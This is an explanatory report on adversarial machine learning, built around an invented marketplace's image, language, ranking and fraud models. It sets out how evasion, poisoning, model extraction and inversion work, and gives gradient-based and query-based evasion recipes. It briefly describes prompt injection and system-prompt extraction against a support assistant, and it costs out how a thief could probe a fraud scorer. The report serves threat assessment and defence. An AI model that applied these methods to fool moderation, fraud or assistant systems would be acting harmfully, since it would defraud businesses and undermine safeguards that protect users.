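# Mapping attacks on machine-learning models by type: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inversion in vision, language, ranking and fraud systems

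## The four attack classes and the four kinds of model

Online businesses use machine-learning models to make many small decisions, such as whether to allow a photograph, which products to show a shopper first, and whether to approve a card payment. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer, and this gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. They can craft an input that the rule gets wrong, tamper with the examples, or study the model's answers to work out the rule or find out whose data went into it. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

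A threat map applies this knowledge to one organisation. For each model the organisation runs, it sets out which attacks are possible, what access they need and what they would cost the attacker and the owner. Every entry rests on a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can send, can see and can change. (The "model" in that phrase describes a person and has nothing to do with the software under attack.)

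### Four classes of attack

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit the training examples. Once the model is in use, it processes new inputs, and its parameters normally stay the same. An attack can damage the model's integrity (whether it gives the right answers), availability (whether people can get a usable service from it) or confidentiality (whether secret information stays secret).

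In *poisoning*, the attacker changes the data or process from which a model learns so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Most poisoners insert or alter examples, but a supplier of ready-made models can also tamper with the parameters directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies poisoning by its breadth. Poisoning damages availability when it makes a model worse on everything, as when a spam filter throws out half of people's legitimate mail and they switch it off. If it changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, it damages integrity. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker controls the examples but somebody else labels them, which is often realistic.

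A *backdoor* is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The attacker has to plant the association during training and then present the trigger during use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both stages.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gives the output the attacker wants, which damages integrity. In the best-known cases the change is too small for a person to notice, but a crude change that works is also evasion. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), which summarises an earlier framework by Biggio and Roli, classes an attack as evasion if the attacker can influence only the inputs to the deployed model, and as poisoning if the attacker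 can also influence the training data.

*Model extraction* also happens while the model is in use. The attacker uses the model's answers to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour, which breaches the model's confidentiality. Attackers commonly build the copy through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distillation is called "adversarial" when the model's owner has not permitted it.

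*Inversion* means learning about the training data from a model, and it takes two forms. In *membership inference*, the attacker infers whether a given record was in the training data. In *data reconstruction*, the attacker recovers the content of training records, or features typical of them. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

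The four classes do not cover every attack. An attacker can send inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time and electricity, which harms availability without poisoning. Copying the parameter file from a server is an ordinary computer break-in, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity. The break-in still belongs in the notes to a threat map, because it changes what every later attacker can do.

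### Four models in one marketplace

The example throughout is an invented online marketplace where independent sellers list goods and shoppers pay by card. It runs an image-moderation classifier, a customer-support language model, a product ranker and a payment-fraud scorer.

The image classifier takes a seller's photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a judgement such as "allowed", "weapon" or "counterfeit logo". It computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, and turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one, usually by the softmax formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). It learns from photographs labelled by human moderators. The people who gain by attacking it are mostly sellers of forbidden goods who want their listings to stay up. A rival seller might instead want a competitor's harmless photographs rejected. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker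 can change thousands of them slightly, which is not possible to the same degree with the other three models.

A large language model takes in text, cut into word fragments (tokens), and gives back a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Developers typically pre-train the model on a huge body of internet text to predict the next token, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers so that it responds as an assistant. People then compare rival answers, and their choices supply a reward signal for further training. In the marketplace, the model's input also includes a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), help pages or order records retrieved by the software, and the customer's message. All of this arrives as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security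 problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A customer might attack the model to get a refund that the rules don't allow, a seller might plant instructions in a product description that the model will process, and a competitor might want a cheap copy of the whole assistant.

A *ranker* is a recommender or search model that puts items in order for a user or a query. The marketplace's ranker takes in the shopper's search words and history and each candidate product's title, price, ratings and past sales, then scores every product and returns a sorted list. It learns from shoppers' later clicks, purchases and reviews, so anyone with an account can add a little to its training data without breaking into the system. Sellers gain from attacking it because products near the top of the page sell more, and pushing a rival down can be worth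 nearly as much as moving up.

The fraud scorer takes in a row of facts about a payment: the amount, the hour, the age of the account, the distance between billing and delivery addresses, and the number of cards the same device has used this week. It returns a score between 0 and 1, which the marketplace uses to approve, review or block the payment. It learns from past payments labelled by investigators and by cardholders who dispute a charge, often weeks later. The obvious attackers are thieves with stolen cards. They can choose the amount and the hour but cannot make a new account older, and any realistic test has to respect such limits.

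Like many commercial systems, the ranker and the fraud scorer are vulnerable to poisoning because their owners keep retraining them on fresh data. Attackers relied on this retraining in the real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collect, including attacks on a chatbot and a spam filter.

### What the attacker has and sees

*White-box access* means having the model's parameters, which let an attacker calculate privately, as often as needed, how each change to an input would change the output. *Black-box access* means only being able to query the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker more strictly, as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They place a wide range of cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or one who knows which features the system computes from each input.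 Knowing the features matters in finance, where much of the work is building useful ones from raw records.

An attacker with black-box access may have *score access*, which reveals the model's numerical confidences, or *label-only access*, which reveals only its final decision. Much of the literature calls label-only access "decision-based". Suppose a thief tries a payment, lowers the amount and tries again. If the system returned its fraud score, a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would show that the change had helped. If it returned only "declined" both times, the thief couldn't tell whether the change had helped and would have to keep guessing until a payment went through. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, lists black-box model extraction as four separate threats, according to whether the attacker sees scores or only decisions and whether the attacker holds the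 original training data or a substitute.

These categories suit classifiers best. A ranker shows users an order, which reveals more than a single label but less than the scores. A language-model service may return only text or also token probabilities, and it may or may not let customers adjust how it samples tokens. A careful threat map therefore specifies what each interface returns instead of just labelling it "black-box". Access can also change during an attack, because an attacker who has extracted a good copy of a model can use white-box methods to develop an attack on the copy and then try it on the original.

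### Counting hits and false alarms

For any test that flags cases of something, such as fraud or attempted attacks, the *true-positive rate* is the share of real cases that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and blocks every payment that scores above 0.8. It blocks 80 of the fraudulent payments and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so the true-positive rate is 80/100, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 99/9,900, or 1%. More than half of the blocked payments (99 out of 179) are honest, because honest payments are so much more common. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might block 90 fraudulent payments and 297 honest ones, raising the rates to 90% and 3%, so either rate means very little without the other.

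If the thieves behind those 80 blocked payments adjust and retry each one once, and 30 get through, the true-positive rate drops to 50%. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, so an owner who watches only complaints from honest customers won't notice the change. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within a stated number of tries. Here it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It would probably be higher with ten tries per payment, so the definition has to include the number of tries.

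If the marketplace then adds a defence, the informative test is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defence, because repeating the old attack proves little.

Membership inference also uses true-positive and false-positive rates, but here the attacker runs the test. A true positive is a training record correctly flagged as one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker who checks a million records from outside the training set will wrongly flag about ten thousand of them.

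### How NIST arranges the field

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They use separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The marketplace's image classifier and fraud scorer are predictive, and its support model is generative. The ranker fits best with the predictive systems because it scores existing products, though NIST's list of the data types that researchers commonly attack does not include rankings.

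The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive AI: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The generative taxonomy keeps these and adds misuse enablement, where the attacker wants to get past the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. It also adds a capability, "resource control", which is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will later take in.

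The most visible difference is that the generative taxonomy has two families of prompting attack where the predictive one has evasion. In *direct prompting*, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text; a *jailbreak* is a direct prompt meant to defeat the model's restrictions. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes, and the user is frequently the victim. Both change an input to a deployed model to get the output the attacker wants, so both count as evasion as defined above. They can have wider effects than evasion of a classifier, though. A prompt that makes the support model print its confidential instructions uses evasion to breach confidentiality, and a threat map should record both the method and the effect.

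| Attack class | Stage | What it damages | NIST: predictive AI | NIST: generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Integrity; with language models, sometimes confidentiality or availability | Evasion, under integrity | Prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, under several goals |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Data, clean-label, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, under availability or integrity | Mostly under availability and integrity; backdoors also under privacy; model poisoning under supply chain |
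| Model extraction | Use | Confidentiality of the model | Under privacy | Under privacy in the text and diagram; missing from the index |
| Inversion | Use | Confidentiality of the training data | Reconstruction and membership inference, under privacy | Membership inference and data extraction, under privacy |

The index, new in the 2025 edition, gives each attack an identifier that anyone mapping attacks can cite (evasion is NISTAML.022). It needs some care because it has no entry for extraction, and the publication page of Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the index's first page.

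Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that filing model extraction under privacy is a convention of the field; traditional security would class it under confidentiality. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, acknowledges that extraction strictly targets the model's confidentiality and nobody's privacy, but includes it partly because a stolen copy can help with membership inference and inversion. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, lists model theft separately from the privacy risks. A separate heading is safer for a working map because the defences differ. *Differential privacy*, a training guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model, protects against membership inference and reconstruction but gives no guarantee against extraction, which an owner could easily miss if all three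 were grouped under privacy.

### Two words with several meanings

"Extraction" can refer to the model or to the data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "training data extraction" for prompting a generative model until it outputs pieces of its training set. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) uses "model extraction" for both copying a model and stealing its training data. "Prompt extraction" is the theft of a system prompt. From here on, "extraction" alone means copying a model, and "data reconstruction" means getting training text out of a language model.

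"Inversion" is used even less consistently. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) defines it as recovering training data or sensitive characteristics from a trained model, and says attackers usually get representative examples, attributes or part of the data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that rebuild a typical member of a class. The harm this does depends on the class. A typical "weapon" exposes nobody, but if a face-recognition system has one class per person, the typical member of a class is that person's face. *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (2023) uses the word for a different task, working back from a model's output to the input that produced it, whether or not that input was in the training data.

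Most authors treat membership inference as a separate attack from inversion, so this report uses "inversion" more broadly than usual. A reader who meets the term in a supplier's security report should ask which sense the supplier intends. *Property inference*, a related attack, fits neither of the two forms of inversion covered here. It recovers a statistic about the whole training set, such as the share of fraudulent payments, without exposing any single record. A marketplace that regards its fraud rate as a trade secret would list property inference separately.

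## Recording access, motive and cost for each model

A threat map is easiest to draw up in a fixed order. The reviewer lists every interface of a model, records who can use each one and what it reveals, notes what an attacker would gain, estimates what the attacker would spend, and only then gives a rating. A reviewer who started with the rating would be tempted to copy it from a well-known attack on another system.

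### From interfaces to a rating

The first step is to list the models. *General controls*, guidance from the open security project OWASP AI Exchange, recommends that an organisation, at a minimum, inventory its current AI use and its ideas for future use, then analyse the risks to identify threats, controls and the people responsible.

An interface here is any place where data an outsider can influence enters the model, or where anything the model computes leaves it. The fraud scorer's obvious interface is the checkout page. But the model may also score a card when a shopper saves it to an account, investigators see its scores on an internal screen, a log file stores them, and the software supplier may keep a test copy. Reviewers who count only the checkout page miss these other interfaces. A contractor who can open the log has access to scores even if a thief at the checkout does not.

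For each interface, the reviewer records who can send inputs and what comes back, and for each model, who can add to the training data. A first pass over the invented marketplace might look like this:

| Model | Who can send inputs | What comes back | Who can add to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Any seller | The listing goes live or a notice gives the reason for refusal | Sellers, through their photographs; moderators, through their labels |
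| Support language model | Customers; sellers, through product descriptions that the software retrieves | Text, and sometimes a refund | The supplier of the base model; authors of web pages; customers whose chats the company reuses |
| Ranker | Shoppers, through searches; sellers, through titles and prices | An ordered list | Anyone with an account, through clicks, purchases and reviews |
| Fraud scorer | Anyone with a card number | "Approved" or "declined", and the time the answer took | Cardholders who dispute charges, or don't; investigators |

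The timing in the last row is easy to overlook. If the marketplace refuses some payments instantly and others after an hour of human review, a thief can infer from the delay roughly where the score fell.

The attacker's gain should name a person and, where possible, a sum. "A seller of counterfeit watches keeps a listing up for another week" is something a reviewer can put a price on. The cost has several parts, and a simple ratio is enough to compare it with the gain:

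*r* = *G* / (*F* + *aA* + *qc*)

Here *G* is what the attacker expects to earn, *F* is any one-off spending on tools or skill, *a* is the number of accounts needed, *A* is the price of each account, *q* is the number of queries, and *c* is the price of each query. The price of a query varies widely between systems. A seller can upload another photograph for almost nothing, but a thief whose payment is declined may no longer be able to use the card.

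The last item to record is evidence that the attack works. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has a convenient scale for this. Its *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

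No standard turns these records into a rating. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a matter of how far something threatens a system and how bad the outcome would be, but make no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The following rule is one workable choice, and an organisation can move its thresholds:

1. If nobody has a route to the attack, rate the pair low and write down the fact that closes the route.
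2. Otherwise, rate it low if *r* is below 1, medium if it is between 1 and 5, and high if it is above 5.
3. If nobody has made the attack work outside research on this kind of system, go no higher than medium.
4. If one success would cost the owner more than a limit fixed beforehand, go up one level.

The bands are wide because the estimates are rough. The third step covers the kind of system because ATLAS assigns its levels to techniques, and an evasion technique that criminals have used against face recognition may never have worked on a fraud scorer. The fourth step accounts for attackers who don't want money, and for cases where a small gain for the attacker means a large loss for the owner.

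Four models and four attack classes make sixteen pairs. Each pair gets a rating, even when the answer looks obvious, because a blank cell could mean either "impossible" or "nobody checked". If a model has several interfaces, the pair gets the highest rating among them.

### The fraud scorer's row

Every figure in this row is invented for illustration. The attacker is a thief with a supply of stolen cards. Each query costs the thief €10, most of it the price of a card that stops working. Each fraudulent payment that goes through earns the thief €60 after expenses and costs the marketplace €220 in goods and dispute fees. The marketplace has set the limit in step 4 at €100,000.

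For evasion, the thief looks for a combination of amount, hour and delivery address that gets approved, then reuses it until the marketplace notices. If the interface returns only "approved" or "declined", the search takes 24 failed tries and costs €240. The combination then works for eight payments, which earn €480, so the ratio *r* is 2 and the rating is medium. If the interface returns the score instead, the thief finds a working combination in six tries, for €60. This raises *r* to 8 and the rating to high, although the model is the same. Step 3 doesn't lower the rating, because thieves routinely probe payment checks.

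To poison the scorer, the thief makes purchases that nobody will dispute, so they are labelled legitimate. The purchases follow a pattern that later frauds will copy, and after retraining the scorer treats that pattern as legitimate. Thirty accounts at €20 each and 300 purchases that each lose €10 on resale cost €3,600, but the 40 extra frauds bring in only €2,400. Score access helps only a little, by showing the thief when to stop.

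A copy of the scorer would let the thief plan payments in private. Suppose the copy supports 200 frauds, worth €12,000 in total, before the marketplace retrains the original. Building the copy takes 5,000 payments if each answer gives only a decision, or 500 if it also includes a score.

Hardly anyone would pay for an inversion attack here. Confirming that a payment was in the training data shows little more than that someone shopped at the marketplace, which is worth perhaps €20 to a curious acquaintance.

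| Attack | Thief's gain | Cost to the owner | Cost and rating, decision only | Cost and rating, score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | €480 | €1,760 | €240: medium (*r* = 2) | €60: high (*r* = 8) |
| Poisoning | €2,400 | €8,800 | €3,600: low (*r* = 0.67) | €3,000: low (*r* = 0.8) |
| Extraction | €12,000 | €44,000 | €50,000: low (*r* = 0.24) | €5,000: medium (*r* = 2.4) |
| Inversion | €20 | €500 | €100: low (*r* = 0.2) | €50: low (*r* = 0.4) |

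The ratings in this row are sensitive to numbers unrelated to machine learning. If the marketplace took longer to notice and the thief got 21 payments through instead of eight, evasion would rate high even without the score (€1,260 against €240). A faster dispute process could therefore improve this rating as much as a better model. The inversion rating would also change if the training set held only confirmed fraudsters, because revealing that someone was in it would amount to accusing them of fraud, and the owner's loss from a single disclosure could exceed the limit.

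### What attackers do in practice

Invented numbers need checking against what real attackers do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the best-known evidence on this, compares academic research with industry experience. It concludes that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, which suggests that they rarely need anything more sophisticated. A large share of the research literature, by contrast, relies on gradients, the slopes that a white-box attacker calculates to find useful changes to an input. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton, and its material included 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest.

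The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" goes slightly beyond what anyone can know. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports the finding as the team being unable to identify an attacker who computed gradients. An attacker who did so on a private copy of a model would leave behind only an odd-looking input, and an investigator might never learn how it was made. The finding is still useful for a threat map because it bears on *F*, the one-off cost. If simple tricks work, the attacker needs no specialist, and the rating should go up. The finding does not imply that real attackers don't evade models.

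Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, the usual historical reference on defenders, and found that practitioners lacked the tactical and strategic tools to deal with attacks on machine-learning models. The study is a poor guide to how well prepared companies are now because it predates most companies' use of language models to answer customers. It also did not measure how often attacks happen.

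Recent incident data comes mostly as collections of cases. ATLAS had 33 case studies in its autumn 2025 release, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for the November version. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 20 new ones from one phase of a joint project with companies including JPMorganChase, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. These cases are good evidence that a technique has worked somewhere, but they can't show how often attacks happen. The total can grow because contributors submit more cases or because there are more attacks, and nobody can submit an attack that went unnoticed.

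Threat models copied from image research cause a different kind of error. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a network in that research counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test images correctly. The paper found it unclear how this standard applies to deployed vision systems, let alone to models in other fields.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons why gradient attacks are impractical in network intrusion detection, where a model looks for hostile traffic. Real attackers don't have the model's gradients, outsiders are not meant to query the detector, and the features constrain one another, so changing one at will produces traffic that could not exist. "Blind" changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor answers from it, are more practical.

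The marketplace's fraud scorer resembles an intrusion detector in its constrained features, but a thief at the checkout, unlike an intruder, gets an answer to every attempt. So a reviewer has to return to the access record instead of copying the intrusion-detection threat model.

Laboratory success rates mislead because they leave out what an attack costs. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites reports of success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, but finds that such attacks are less effective against real cloud services than the research papers suggest, because of common measurement mistakes in those papers. Even if the 95% figure were right and applied to the fraud scorer, a thief who spent 1,000 queries at €10 each to get one payment approved would pay €10,000 for a 95% chance of earning €60. The same success rate could justify a high rating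 for the image classifier, where another upload is nearly free.

### What ATLAS, OWASP and NIST contribute

The public catalogues help most in checking for omissions and in giving each entry a name that other people will recognise.

ATLAS is the best of them for evidence. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's successive aims, and includes preparatory steps that a list of model attacks would omit. One entry, reproduced in a MISP copy of the catalogue, covers physical countermeasures such as patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, and laser pointers aimed at a sensor. For example, a seller could stick a printed pattern on a forbidden item before photographing it, tampering with the input before any software is involved.

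Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by maturity and that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases. The autumn 2025 version had 66 techniques and the November one had 84, by Vectra AI's count, so a map should record which version its author consulted. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents (systems that take actions on their own), so a reviewer of the fraud scorer may get more from MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework. MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* describe it as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques based on their behaviour.

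OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, has separate lists for machine learning in general and for applications built on language models. Its *Machine Learning Security Top 10* is still a draft that changes frequently. Astra lists the ten entries as input manipulation, data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, AI supply-chain attacks, transfer-learning attacks, model skewing, output integrity attacks and model poisoning. The output integrity entry is useful when assessing the fraud scorer, because somebody who can change "declined" to "approved" on its way to the payment system doesn't need to fool the model. The list also covers non-adversarial problems such as poor security practices in engineering work.

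The language-model list fits the support assistant better. Its 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and includes an entry for leaked system prompts. Both lists are short enough for an engineering team to go through in a meeting, but an entry's rank in a top ten doesn't measure the cost of an attack on a particular company.

NIST's taxonomy mainly contributes vocabulary and identifiers. For example, the fraud scorer's extraction entry can cite NISTAML.031, which the index lists only for predictive systems.

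### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

European law will require work of this kind for some systems. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list does not mention extraction or inversion by name, though "confidentiality attacks" seems broad enough to cover both.

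Article 15(4) deals separately with errors, faults and inconsistencies. An owner who sees a model's performance fall may not know which paragraph applies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes, and that either kind can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

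The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The map should therefore record when each system went into service and when its design last changed.

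The marketplace's fraud scorer probably isn't high-risk. Point 5(b) of Annex III, as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, but makes an exception for those used to detect financial fraud. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the exception applies where fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Some fraud detectors are still high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples, a system that flags signs of fraud in applications for public benefits, is high-risk under point 5(a) even though a human decides each case. If the marketplace began to offer payment by instalments and built a new version of the scorer mainly to decide who qualified for credit, the exception would not cover that version.

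## Testing an image model for evasion

Suppose a seller of banned knives wants to get a photograph past a marketplace's image classifier. A tester playing the seller needs to know how small a change to the photograph would fool the classifier, what access the seller would need to find that change, and how many uploads it would take.

### Why small changes suffice

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results, which gives the score *w*·*x*. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Each value then contributes ε|*w*ᵢ|, so the score rises by

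Δ = ε Σ|*w*ᵢ|

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness steps. People rarely notice a change this small in an ordinary photograph. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001, the score can shift by 8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 4.7. Suppose the model has only two classes, "weapon" and "allowed", and the score is the gap between their logits. If the knife photograph starts with a score of 3, its probability of "weapon" is 95%. A shift of 4.7 takes the score to −1.7 and the probability to 15%.

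Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001 and the attacker chooses each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is about 0.012. So a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still fail against an attacker who knows the weights.

Many real image classifiers behave roughly like linear models when the image changes only slightly, although they aren't linear. The gradient, which has one slope for each pixel value, then takes the place of the weights.

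### Attacks with the model's parameters

Training reduces a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how badly the output for image *x* fits the correct label *y*. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* does this in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The attacker runs the image through the model and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then adds ε to the values where the gradient is positive, subtracts ε where it is negative, and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

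One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient there and take a step, for example with α = 2/255.
3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
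4. Repeat for perhaps 10 to 100 steps. If the model still gives the right answer, start again from another random point.

The seller wants one particular wrong answer, "allowed", so they would use a targeted version, which replaces *y* with "allowed" and steps in the direction that reduces the loss.

### Attacks without the parameters

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker runs PGD on a different model, called a surrogate, and sends the result to the target. This can work because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. The surrogate can be a public model or a copy extracted from the target. Attacking several surrogates at once usually helps, since a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on features specific to one.

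Query attacks use the target model's outputs. An attacker who can see the scores can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel value slightly and comparing the results, but this would take 301,056 queries per gradient. Changing whole tiles of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the number to 1,176. Square Attack doesn't calculate a gradient. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the score moves in the direction the attacker wants.

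An attacker with label-only access can start with a photograph that the classifier accepts and blend it towards the knife photograph as long as the classifier still accepts the result. The marketplace's sellers would have to use this method or a transfer attack, because they never see a score. They can upload images easily, but a moderator can easily spot a long series of refusals for near-identical images.

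### Why weak tests overstated robustness

A defence can make gradients useless without removing the model's underlying weakness. If a program rounds every pixel value before classification, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. PGD then makes no progress, and a tester who uses only PGD will report that the model is robust. An attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when calculating the gradient.

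AutoAttack made it harder for a model to appear robust because of a weak test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as a widely accepted combination of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the last is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

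The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In a demonstration in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack and 29 under plain PGD. The first of AutoAttack's PGD versions left 27 correct, and the second left 26. The difference is often about this size. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the accuracy of a set of ImageNet classifiers was 2 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD, and some models ranked differently under the stronger test.

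AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. RobustBench therefore also publishes the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Three entries on its CIFAR-10 list add a component to an existing robust model:

| Added component | Robust accuracy of the original model | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
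| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Every component seemed to help under AutoAttack but left the model slightly less robust against an attack adapted to it. For the first row, the successful attack transferred adversarial images from the original model. For the other two, it replaced the new component with a smooth substitute, much like the method used for rounding. Adaptive attacks are therefore still necessary even when a supplier quotes an AutoAttack score.

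### The best scores and what they cost

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The top model on RobustBench in April 2026 classified 93.68% of the unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack with ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the top model in May 2026 scored 78.62% on unaltered images and 59.68% under attack with a smaller limit of 4/255, according to Croce and colleagues. Ordinary models score zero under attack on both lists.

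The ordinary ImageNet model on the list, which has a clean accuracy of 76.52%, is a ResNet-50, a much smaller and older design than the leader, so comparing the two doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same designs and found the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 7.6 points, although more than half of those comparisons used a closely related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

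A loss of 8.5 percentage points of accuracy would mean 850 extra mistakes in every 10,000 photographs. A moderation classifier with only a few classes would probably lose less, but its owner should measure the loss before accepting it.

Much of the progress on these leaderboards has come from larger models and more training data. An influential 2018 model kept 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites later gains on CIFAR-10 from 50 million additional training images and on ImageNet from larger models. The current top model on CIFAR-10 used 300 million synthetic images.

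That leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. It puts human performance at only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A fairer measure of the remaining gap is therefore about 16 points rather than 26. Scale has narrowed the gap, but on these estimates more computing alone won't close it with current methods.

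### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker can also change the object in front of the camera. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test on four recent cars from popular US brands.

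Researchers reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the recogniser. They prepared each attack on two public detection models, then tried it on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise. This made 30 combinations, each run three times on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised every speed-limit sign.

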